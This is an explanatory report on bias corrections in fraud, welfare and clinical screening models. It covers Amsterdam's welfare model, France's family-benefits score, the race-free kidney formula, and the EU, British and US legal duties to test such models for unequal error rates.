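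Before the correction, a bank that refused everyone with an estimated fraud risk of 8% or more would have refused all 2,000 applicants. After it, the bank refuses 1,000 of them and still stops 160 of the 200 frauds. The 480 honest older women and 480 honest younger men all get accounts.

Multicalibration improves the risk estimates themselves, which suits the approach of Corbett-Davies and Goel. It won't correct a biased label or equalise false positive rates where base rates differ. Each group on the list also needs enough cases at each score to estimate a rate.

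### Levelling down

Suppose a model misses 20% of sick patients in group A and 30% in group B. Raising group A's miss rate to 30% would close the gap, but if group A has 1,000 sick patients, 100 more of them would go without help and nobody would be better off. This is called levelling down, and it would look like a success in a report that gives only the size of the gap.

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Haoran Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods on medical models. The methods that made performance equal across groups did so by making it worse for every group. Chen, Li and colleagues cite similar findings from other research on images and language in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025).

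Models that use tables of data, as most fraud models do, seem to behave differently. Chen and colleagues tested eight corrections on 44 such tasks, including one dataset on healthcare needs. The corrections usually helped the disadvantaged group and harmed the advantaged group. Depending on the method, the share of deserving people who got the favourable result rose substantially for the disadvantaged group in 22% to 88% of tasks, and fell substantially for the advantaged group in 25% to 63%. The bank results fit this pattern, since older applicants were wrongly flagged less often and younger applicants more often.

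Correcting a tabular model can still make groups more equal without helping any of them. In one of Narla's lending tests, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction made the predicted default rates almost equal by raising them from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The tool also changed how it weighed the two kinds of error, so the fairness rule may not be the only cause of the increase. An organisation should therefore check how a correction changes each group's error rates, as well as the gap between groups.

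### Improving results for the worst-served group

One way to avoid levelling down is to minimise the highest error rate of any group instead of the difference between groups, because making the model worse for a group with fewer errors doesn't lower that highest rate. Zhang and colleagues tested such methods on chest X-rays and found that they worked no better than balancing the training data.

Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag argue in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) that when a gap in error rates comes from too few examples or missing information, developers should collect better data instead of constraining the model. They suggest checking how the error changes as the training data grow. If a model misses 30% of group B's sick patients after training on 1,000 patients from the group, 26% after 2,000 and 23% after 4,000, adding more of them to the training data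 will probably help. If the rate stays at 30%, the hospital needs a more informative input, such as an oximeter that works equally well on dark skin.

Better data take time to collect, but an organisation can meanwhile treat only the worst-served group more leniently, as in the last row of the threshold table. There, honest older applicants receive half as many wrong flags and younger ones receive no more than before, but the bank misses 52 more frauds than with a single threshold. Chen and colleagues similarly applied the best existing correction only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the correction to everyone.

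The share of people receiving the favourable result rose by only 1 percentage point on average. A bank might accept that, but a hospital with enough nurses to call 3% of its patients would need a third more nurses to call 4%. This approach also treats people differently by group, so it faces the same legal objection as separate thresholds.

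## What happened when live systems were corrected

Researchers tested most of those corrections on stored records, where nobody's benefit or treatment depended on the result. In systems that affected real people, Amsterdam changed the weights in its training data, the French family-benefits agency changed its model's inputs, and American laboratories changed a formula used in the transplant system.

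### Amsterdam's welfare model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each new welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to screen applications in place of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

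The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label depended partly on subjective judgement.

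Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates for the first version. The city could not share individual records under data protection law, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
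| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |

Among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Yet flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct than flags on Dutch applicants. The same was true of flags on people with a foreign background in Sweden's parental-benefit model.

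Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of each group that did not need investigating. This implies that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the table and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating. The cases in the table therefore resemble the training data, in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants. The difference in base rates explains part of the gap in false positive rates, but those base rates came from staff judgements that could have been biased.

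### Why the city chose the false positive share

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. It rejected the false discovery rate because that rate measures how efficiently the model picks cases, not how many people in a group it wrongly flags.

The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the agency has to check only the flagged cases.

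But even when a model wrongly flags the same share of each group, honest people in one group can be more likely to be flagged than those in the other. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, the false positive rates would be about 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, given the base rates above. Among ordinary applications, where problems were much rarer, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged would be close to the false positive rate.

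### What reweighting achieved

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

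The team then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other applications.

After this change, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The Pulitzer Center reports that, in internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model treats groups more equally than existing practice does on almost all sensitive characteristics.

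The correction had side effects. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened too. The city had not compared parents with non-parents in its bias analysis. The gap between men and women remained because the team had not tried to correct it.

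Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the results by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, objected to the whole project. It argued in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

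### The pilot reversed the gap

Amsterdam used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (The City of Amsterdam dates the pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August.) The model only selected applications for a closer look. An enforcement officer decided whether each one needed investigating, a second officer investigated it, and a third employee made the final decision.

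The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more applications for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The comparison with caseworkers relied on earlier figures, because the model had replaced their first screening during the pilot.

Some of the project team wanted another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify using a model with such a bias. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

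Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose mistakes had also disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that stopping it left that bias in place. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

The excess flags are the easiest part to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases need investigating will overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants. If about 7% of live applications needed investigating, and were otherwise similar to the training cases with the same label, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of only about 9%:

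odds in training = 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27

odds among live applicants = 1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) = 0.096, or a chance of 8.7%

The city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94 to flag only people with a 56% chance of needing an investigation. Lighthouse Reports likewise concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have solved this problem. But a higher threshold might not have removed the reversed gap.

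A change in who applied plausibly caused the reversal. The city had chosen its weights to offset a bias found in applications from 2021 and early 2022, a period that fell partly in the pandemic. If the link between nationality and the model's inputs had weakened by 2023, the same weights would have overcorrected. Fairness corrections for chest X-ray models failed in a similar way when researchers moved the models to new hospitals.

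The labels could also have contributed. If investigators in the pilot judged borderline cases differently from those who produced the training data, the measured errors would have changed even with the same kind of applicants. But the model probably did not just copy the caseworkers' bias, because the first version learned from the same past investigations and erred in the opposite direction.

Chance may account for some of the difference between women and men. If the model wrongly flagged 110 of 800 women and 90 of 800 men in the pilot, the ratio would be the 1.22 reported, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.94 to 1.59. With fewer wrong flags, the interval would be wider. The difference is therefore weak evidence of a lasting bias.

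The data are also in some doubt because, when the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test cases. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed slightly from the published ones, though Lighthouse Reports judged the differences too small to change the main findings. A longer pilot with a higher threshold would have helped distinguish a temporary fault from a lasting one, but it would also have exposed more applicants to needless investigations.

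### France's family-benefits score

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) oversees family, housing and income benefits for 13.8 million French households. Every month, it gives each household a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it has been overpaid. Since 2018 the model's target has been an overpayment of at least €600 that lasts at least six months, whether the claimant made an honest mistake or lied. Local offices use a list ranked by score to help choose whom to check.

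In 2024 the model led to 166,000 checks, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). These were under 1% of all the agency's checks, most of which are automatic corrections using data from other public bodies. But they made up 46% of in-person checks, during which an inspector can enter the home and question the neighbours. Only 7% of the checks prompted by the model led to a finding of fraud.

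In October 2025 the agency's statisticians compared the households selected by the old model, built in 2018, with those selected by its planned replacement. The study became public through a lawsuit against the agency. In *Mémoire en réplique*, the associations' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, quotes the following figures for the old model. The last column, calculated from the others, compares each group with all other households.

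| Group | Share of all households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of the model's checks in 2024 | Relative likelihood of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% | 5.0 |
| Receiving minimum-income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% | 7.0 |
| Main claimant unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% | 2.5 |
| One adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% | 3.4 |
| Three or more children | 11% | 19% | 24% | 2.6 |
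| Receiving disabled-child allowance | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 2.0 |

None of these figures is an error rate, and some of the differences reflect a real difference in risk. The agency's random checks found large, long-lasting overpayments in 31% of single-parent households and 18% of all households, according to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). This implies a rate of about 15.5% for other households. Single parents therefore had roughly twice the risk of other households, but were four times as likely to be among the top 5% of scores.

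As with other screening systems, a modest difference between groups in average risk can produce a much larger ratio between their shares of the highest scores. If the top 5% of scores were equally precise for both groups, a single parent without such an overpayment would be almost five times as likely as someone else without one to score in the top 5%. If precision were 50% for everyone else, it would have to be about 90% for single parents for the two false positive rates to be equal.

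### The French redesign

The agency began using its new model in January 2026 and published the code on 15 January. It had previously refused to release the version in use. The agency said it redesigned the model mainly because the old one relied on data from 2015 to 2017, from before several benefit reforms, and because it wanted to consider discrimination from the start of the design process.

The new training data come from 12,000 households that staff had picked at random and checked, and 18% of them had a large, long-lasting overpayment. Random selection avoids the selective labels problem that affected Rotterdam's model. The agency also plans to leave the model unchanged for several years, so the checks it prompts won't feed back into its training.

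The designers removed gender, address, nationality, records of earlier checks, and how often people had contacted the agency. They kept other sensitive inputs only if benefit rules could explain a link to overpayments. For example, a household with a child over 19 scores higher because the child may have started work or be about to lose entitlement. The designers also considered disability benefits under this rule, but these did not predict overpayments well enough to stay in the final model.

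The new model is a logistic regression, which multiplies a household's odds of overpayment by a published number, or odds ratio, for each characteristic. Suppose a household without any of the risk factors has a 10% chance of an overpayment, or odds of 1 to 9. Receiving over €250 a month of the activity bonus, a top-up for low-paid workers, multiplies the odds by 2.6. Receiving €200 to €1,400 a month in total benefits multiplies them by 1.8. The chance is then:

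odds = 1/9 × 2.6 × 1.8 = 0.52

chance = 0.52 / 1.52 = 34%

A child over 19 multiplies the odds by a further 2.1, which raises the chance to 52%.

These numbers come from the second of two formulas. The agency uses the first, with 17 inputs, for months before income declarations came pre-filled with data from employers and other public bodies. It uses the second, with 11 inputs, for the months since. During the changeover, a household's score combines the two according to how many months fall in each period. By March 2027 the agency will use only the second.

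Pre-filled forms may reduce unequal checks more than the careful choice of inputs did. Single parents made up 43% of the top 5% of scores under both the old model and the first new formula. Their share fell to 40% under the second formula, making a single parent about 3.5 times as likely as another household to be in the top 5%, down from four times. The second formula also no longer included several inputs that had raised scores, such as the amount of minimum-income benefit a household receives.

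One new input could penalise claimants for being careful. The model multiplies the odds by 2.9 if someone lowers the pre-filled income figure by an average of more than €150 a month in at least two quarterly declarations and a specialist team has not checked the change. In the agency's data, 48% of households in this position had been substantially overpaid. The other 52% had not, and some of them could have been correcting an employer's mistake.

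In tests from April to July 2025, the new model found large overpayments more often than the old one, and the average overpayment it found was larger, according to CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). Members of the agency's ethics committee noted that the new model made little difference for most of the groups studied. The agency agreed, explaining that the basic structure of the benefits had changed little.

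### How more checks could make the gap look smaller

The agency plans to move staff from checks made obsolete by pre-filled forms to checks prompted by the model. Its working group noted that this would reduce the share of single parents among those checked, because inspectors would go further down the ranked list. The group expected single parents to make up about 50% of the households checked if inspectors checked the top 1% of scores, and 40% to 43% if they checked the top 5%.

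However, the number of single parents checked would rise about fourfold. The top 1% is 138,000 households, about 69,000 of them headed by single parents. The top 5% is 690,000 households, roughly 276,000 to 297,000 of them headed by single parents. Reporting only single parents' share of checks, which would fall, would make this increase look like an improvement.

The agency will monitor how often it checks different groups and how strongly scores influence inspectors' choices. It will also compare the model's success with random selection and with checking the households that receive the most money. Its published plan doesn't include false positive rates or precision by group, although the agency could estimate them from the random checks. Among 12,000 households, the top 5% of scores would include about 600, about 240 of them single parents. Ideally, the agency would use a newer random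 sample that the model wasn't trained on.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Amnesty International (2024) published an English version of their application. Ten more organisations have since joined them.

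The associations argue that the new model discriminates directly, because low income, benefit receipt and family circumstances can all raise a person's score. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations* distinguishes between using such details to calculate someone's benefit, which is necessary, and using them to select people for checks. The associations also allege indirect discrimination, because single mothers, foreign nationals and other protected groups remain overrepresented among people with high scores.

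The agency replies that it cannot avoid inputs related to poverty, because many of the most error-prone benefits depend on income. It says that households with no income would face more checks under random selection than under the model, since they make fewer mistakes than people with low, changing incomes. It also argues that it has too few staff to check people without ranking them by risk.

The associations accept that complicated benefit rules may cause claimants to make mistakes but deny that this justifies checking poor people more. Their objection is reasonable when errors are treated as a sign of dishonesty. It is weaker when the aim is to correct overpayments, because the agency has to find them and random checks would uncover fewer per visit. The agency could reduce the harm by making checks less intrusive and simplifying the rules.

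The two sides also disagree about how much the score influences inspectors, which matters because European data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means. The agency points out that 37% of households scoring at least 0.9 were not checked within a year. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replies that the other 63% were checked, compared with 28% of those scoring between 0.6 and 0.7. According to the agency's working group, inspectors check almost every household in the top 1%. An earlier study commissioned by the agency found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when the model selected a household.

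France's Défenseure des droits, the official responsible for fighting discrimination, told the court in an October 2025 opinion that the agency had not shown that its scoring was free of indirect discrimination, or that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary and appropriate. Her opinion concerns the old model, so the associations have also asked the court, if it rejects their main claim, to end the scoring from 1 January 2026 because of the new model.

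La Quadrature du Net (2026) reported in January that the written phase would close that month and that it expected a public hearing in the spring. The associations want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose ruling would also affect scoring systems in other member states.

### Removing race from kidney estimates

In the American case, the disparity came from an explicit racial adjustment. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Laboratories put a patient's creatinine level, age and sex into a formula that estimates how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. A widely used formula from 2009 also included race. For a man with raised creatinine, measured in milligrams per decilitre, it was:

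estimate = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

Its designers included race because Black participants in their research data had, on average, higher measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. The adjustment raised every Black patient's estimate by 16%, regardless of build or ancestry.

This delayed help for some patients. Adults in the United States start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, or when they begin dialysis. The table shows the creatinine level at which a 50-year-old man's estimate reaches 20.

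| Formula | Creatinine needed |
|---|---|
| 2009, patient not Black | 3.4 |
| 2009, Black patient | 3.8 |
| 2021, any patient | 3.6 |

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race in September 2021. For the same man, it is:

estimate = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The national transplant network barred race-based formulas from its waiting-time rules in July 2022. This helped future patients, but Black patients already on the list had lost time under the old formula. From January 2023, the network gave transplant hospitals a year to identify these patients and apply to have their waiting times corrected. If an old test result would have qualified a patient without the race adjustment, the patient's waiting time could be backdated to that test.

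The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that by mid-March, more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of about two years of credit, and over 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Some of the 2,800 would have received a kidney anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many transplants the credit caused. Because kidneys are scarce, moving one patient up the list makes others wait longer. The credit did nothing for people who had died or had never reached the list, and it depended on hospitals finding old test results.

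The new formula has not made the estimates equally accurate for Black patients and others. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared the formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The 2009 formula overestimated function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by a median of 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, so the difference between the groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5 units. These figures cover a wide range of kidney function, so they don't show the size of the error near the transplant threshold of 20.

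A lower estimate of kidney function helps when it leads to an earlier referral or a place on the transplant list. It can do harm when doctors use it to reduce a drug dose or rule someone out as a kidney donor. Critics of the change therefore worry that Black patients could lose access to some treatments. Inker and colleagues found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and narrowed the difference between groups.

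### Which changes lasted

Amsterdam's weights depended on a statistical pattern among earlier applicants, so the balance could disappear when the pattern changed. Removing an input is more durable because it doesn't depend on who applies. The French model can't use nationality directly, but its other inputs can still reproduce much of the old gap. The race-free kidney formula will continue to give the same estimate to patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine, but the difference in average error between racial groups will also remain unless laboratories add a better measurement.

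The waiting-time credit also shows that changing a model may not repair the harm it has already done. Neither Amsterdam's reweighting nor the French redesign compensated people for earlier needless investigations. The transplant network could identify affected patients because old blood tests showed when each one should have qualified. To do the same, a benefits agency would need records of who was flagged, how long payments were delayed and what investigators found.

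Other responses are harder to judge. The illness-based label for the American care-management score narrowed a gap in past data, Sweden withdrew its parental-benefit model, and Britain's DWP has promised to retrain its advances model but has not published new error rates. Amsterdam measured the results again on live applications, which is how it discovered that its correction had failed.

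## Legal duties to test benefit, insurance and clinical models

None of the main laws on screening models in the European Union, Britain or the United States sets a maximum gap in error rates between groups. As of December 2026, organisations mostly face older discrimination laws, which apply to a model's decisions as they do to a clerk's. Lawmakers have also written rules specifically for AI, but several don't apply yet.

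| Rule | Applies in December 2026? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, from 2 December 2027 | Examining data for bias and reducing it |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Limits on fully automated decisions |
| British public sector equality duty | Yes | Considering the effects on protected groups |
| US health non-discrimination rule | Yes | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce risks |
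| Colorado insurance regulation | Yes, without its planned numerical tests | Internal controls and annual reports |
| Colorado's 2026 AI law | No, from 1 January 2027 | Notices and human review, but no testing |

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. In Britain, race includes nationality, so using a model that raises claimants' scores because they are foreign would normally be direct discrimination. Organisations generally can't justify direct discrimination, although Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets them justify it for age.

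Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The Dutch student-grant rules did not use origin, but their points for education type and distance disadvantaged people of some origins. Such a rule is lawful if the organisation can show it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud. American lawyers call such unequal effects "disparate impact", and the defence is similar.

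EU law prohibits direct and indirect discrimination based on race or sex in benefits and services. Its rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only work, so an older person wrongly flagged by a benefit model has to rely on national law.

A claimant could use a gap in false positive rates as evidence of disadvantage under these laws, even though they don't mention error rates. The organisation might reply that base rates differ and that its flags are equally precise for both groups. That would help explain the gap, but the organisation would still have to show that it could not reasonably have achieved its aim with less harm.

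Suppose an agency's model wrongly flags 1,000 of 10,000 honest foreign nationals and catches 600 frauds. An alternative would wrongly flag 600 of those foreign nationals, treat other honest claimants as the present model does, and catch 590 frauds. It would be hard to call 400 extra wrong flags proportionate when they catch only 10 more frauds. If the alternative caught only 300 frauds, the agency would have a much better defence for keeping its present model.

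Good alternatives may well exist. In the bank experiment, FairGBM made the two age groups' false positive rates much more equal while still catching almost as much fraud. An organisation that has never looked for an alternative is in a weak position to argue that none was available.

### Which models the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act places its strictest testing duties on "high-risk" systems. The table below follows the Act's list of high-risk uses, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces.

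| Use | Class |
|---|---|
| Judging eligibility for public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | High-risk |
| Assessing people's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excepted from the credit category |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | High-risk |
| Ranking emergency calls and triaging emergency patients | High-risk |
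| Screening home or car insurance claims | Not on the list |

The fraud exception is part of the credit category. A bank that screens account applications for fraud can probably rely on it, even though a wrong flag may deny an honest person an account. The benefits category has no such exception, so a welfare agency can't rely on it.

The better reading is that the benefits category covers fraud scores for benefit claims, though no court has settled the point. The category includes reducing and reclaiming benefits, which is the purpose of many fraud checks. An agency could argue that a model which only picks claims for checking doesn't judge eligibility, and the European Commission does exclude a tool that merely recommends which official should assess an application. But a fraud score also affects how closely staff examine a claim and sometimes how long the claimant waits for money.

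A developer can declare that a listed system is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The Act does not allow this for any system that profiles people, so a developer whose model scores individual claimants should not be able to make this declaration. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the amended Act reduces the information that developers who make the declaration must put in a public database. This may make it harder for outsiders to check whether developers respect the limit on profiling.

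### The postponed testing duties

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation came into force six days earlier (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and postponed the rules for the uses in the table to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The official reason is that technical standards and national supervision were delayed (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

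The compliance deadline for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, is 2 August 2028. A sepsis alert or an X-ray model is more likely to fall under this deadline than under the one for emergency triage. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change the systems' design before then.

Once the rules apply, developers will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. The instructions they provide with a system must describe, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. Public bodies, and insurers that use these systems to price life and health cover, must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

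These duties come close to requiring error rates by group. But the Act doesn't specify which error rate to report, and a gap can appear in one rate but not another. In the earlier bank example, reporting only precision would have hidden the gap in false positive rates.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, health and religion. An organisation may therefore need a legal exception just to check whether its model makes more mistakes for one ethnic group. Article 4a of the amended AI Act provides one, allowing organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas lists Article 4a among the changes made in July 2026.

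To use the exception, an organisation must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also control access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers in January 2026 to allow this use only where strictly necessary.

An agency can compare error rates by age, sex, nationality or income without relying on Article 4a, because these are not special categories of data. It needs the article's exception to compare them by ethnicity or disability. The exception's conditions restrict sharing the data, which could make it harder to bring in an outside auditor or have a statistics office link the records.

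### The rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

An organisation can't necessarily avoid this rule by having someone else act on the score. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The parties in the French benefits case also dispute how strongly inspectors rely on scores.

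Article 22 of the GDPR offers weak protection against unequal error rates because an organisation can comply by giving a human real influence over the decision, and human review can widen gaps in error rates as well as narrow them. Britain loosened its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows fully automated decisions in more cases as long as people can challenge them and get a human to intervene.

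### Britain's public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act requires public bodies in Great Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics, but not income.

The most useful precedent is a 2020 facial recognition case, in which the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by never trying to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not release the police from their duty.

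This ruling is the closest thing in force in Britain to a requirement to measure error rates by group. A department cannot assume that a fraud model it buys or builds treats people equally. DWP's comparison of flag rates and precision by age and nationality is the sort of evidence the duty requires, though it does not cover ethnicity.

However, the duty covers only how a public body makes decisions, so DWP could find a large gap, consider it seriously and keep the model. A claimant who wanted to challenge the gap itself would have to argue indirect discrimination, and DWP would have to justify the model. Banks and insurers are outside the duty unless they carry out public functions, but the ban on indirect discrimination applies to them too.

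### The American retreat from unequal effects

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including state benefit agencies and most hospitals. Federal regulations had extended this ban to practices with unequal effects, but in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals could not sue under those regulations, so only the government could enforce them.

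In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal effects, known as disparate impact. The Justice Department removed such rules from its own Title VI regulations that December. If a state agency's model wrongly flags Black claimants more often than others, but nobody intended this, the agency now faces little risk of federal enforcement under Title VI.

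An executive order can't repeal a statute, though. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers unequal effects, and individuals can sue to enforce it, as the homeowners in the State Farm case are doing. States can also enforce their own laws.

### Clinical tools under the health rule

In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a more specific rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include both software and paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*.

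Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other organisations covered by the rule have had two continuing duties. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each of those tools, they must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule applies widely because most clinical models use age or sex. The care-management score that predicted cost used both, so the rule would have covered it. But the score was racially biased even though race was not an input, so a hospital that checked only how age and sex affected the scores would have missed the problem. The rule does not require hospitals to calculate false negative rates for each group, although doing so would be an obvious way to look for a risk.

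A federal court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity but left the rule on decision tools, section 92.210, in place. In June 2026, HHS (2026) announced the ruling and said that core protections remained in effect. The list of cancelled provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include section 92.210.

Enforcement is more doubtful. The American College of Radiology reported that HHS had removed several online compliance guides and gone through a major reorganisation. HHS does not appear to have announced any penalty under section 92.210.

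### Colorado's numerical tests for insurers

Colorado has gone further than most states in defining unfair discrimination by insurers' models. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169*, from 2021, applies when an insurer uses outside data, such as credit scores or shopping habits, or a model built on them. The use is unfair if all of the following are true:

- The data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability.
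- The result is disproportionately negative for that group.
- The negative result "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including the insurer's losses and costs.

The law does not require intent, and its last condition works as a built-in justification. It covers claims handling as well as prices and approvals, so in principle it could apply to a model that wrongly sends one group's claims to investigators more often than other groups'.

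State officials then had to turn these words into a test. Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, from 2023, set out one for life insurance:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity from first name, surname and address.
2. It compares approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for White applicants. It may adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, type of policy and amount of cover.
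3. If a gap is statistically significant (a p-value below 0.05) and is at least 5 percentage points, the insurer must look for the cause.
4. It does the same for premiums, where the trigger is a significant difference and a price at least 5% above the average for all policies.
5. To find the cause, it fits one statistical model without race and another with race, then compares the weight each gives to every piece of outside data.

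The draft would treat any change in a variable's weight once race is included as proof of unfair discrimination. If the weight on credit scores shrinks, for example, credit scores were partly a proxy for race. But weights nearly always change a little when an analyst adds a variable, so this step would also label harmless data discriminatory.

The approval test has the opposite weakness, because serious gaps can pass. The examples below are invented and leave out the adjustments.

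| White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 96% of 20,000 | 92% of 2,000 | Passes, as the gap is under 5 points |
| 86% of 2,000 | 80% of 100 | Passes, as the p-value is about 0.10 |
| 86% of 20,000 | 80% of 1,000 | Fails, so the insurer must look for the cause |

In the first row, the insurer refuses Black applicants twice as often as White ones. The gap is the same size in the second and third rows, but in the second the insurer has too few Black applicants to rule out chance. Estimating applicants' race adds further error.

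This test compares approvals and prices, so even a perfect version would not measure error rates, such as how often an insurer turned away people who were good risks. The draft also does not cover claims.

### What Colorado has put into force

Colorado has not adopted the numerical tests. Until it does, insurers don't have to describe such testing in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, which summarises a state bulletin reissued on 10 June 2026.

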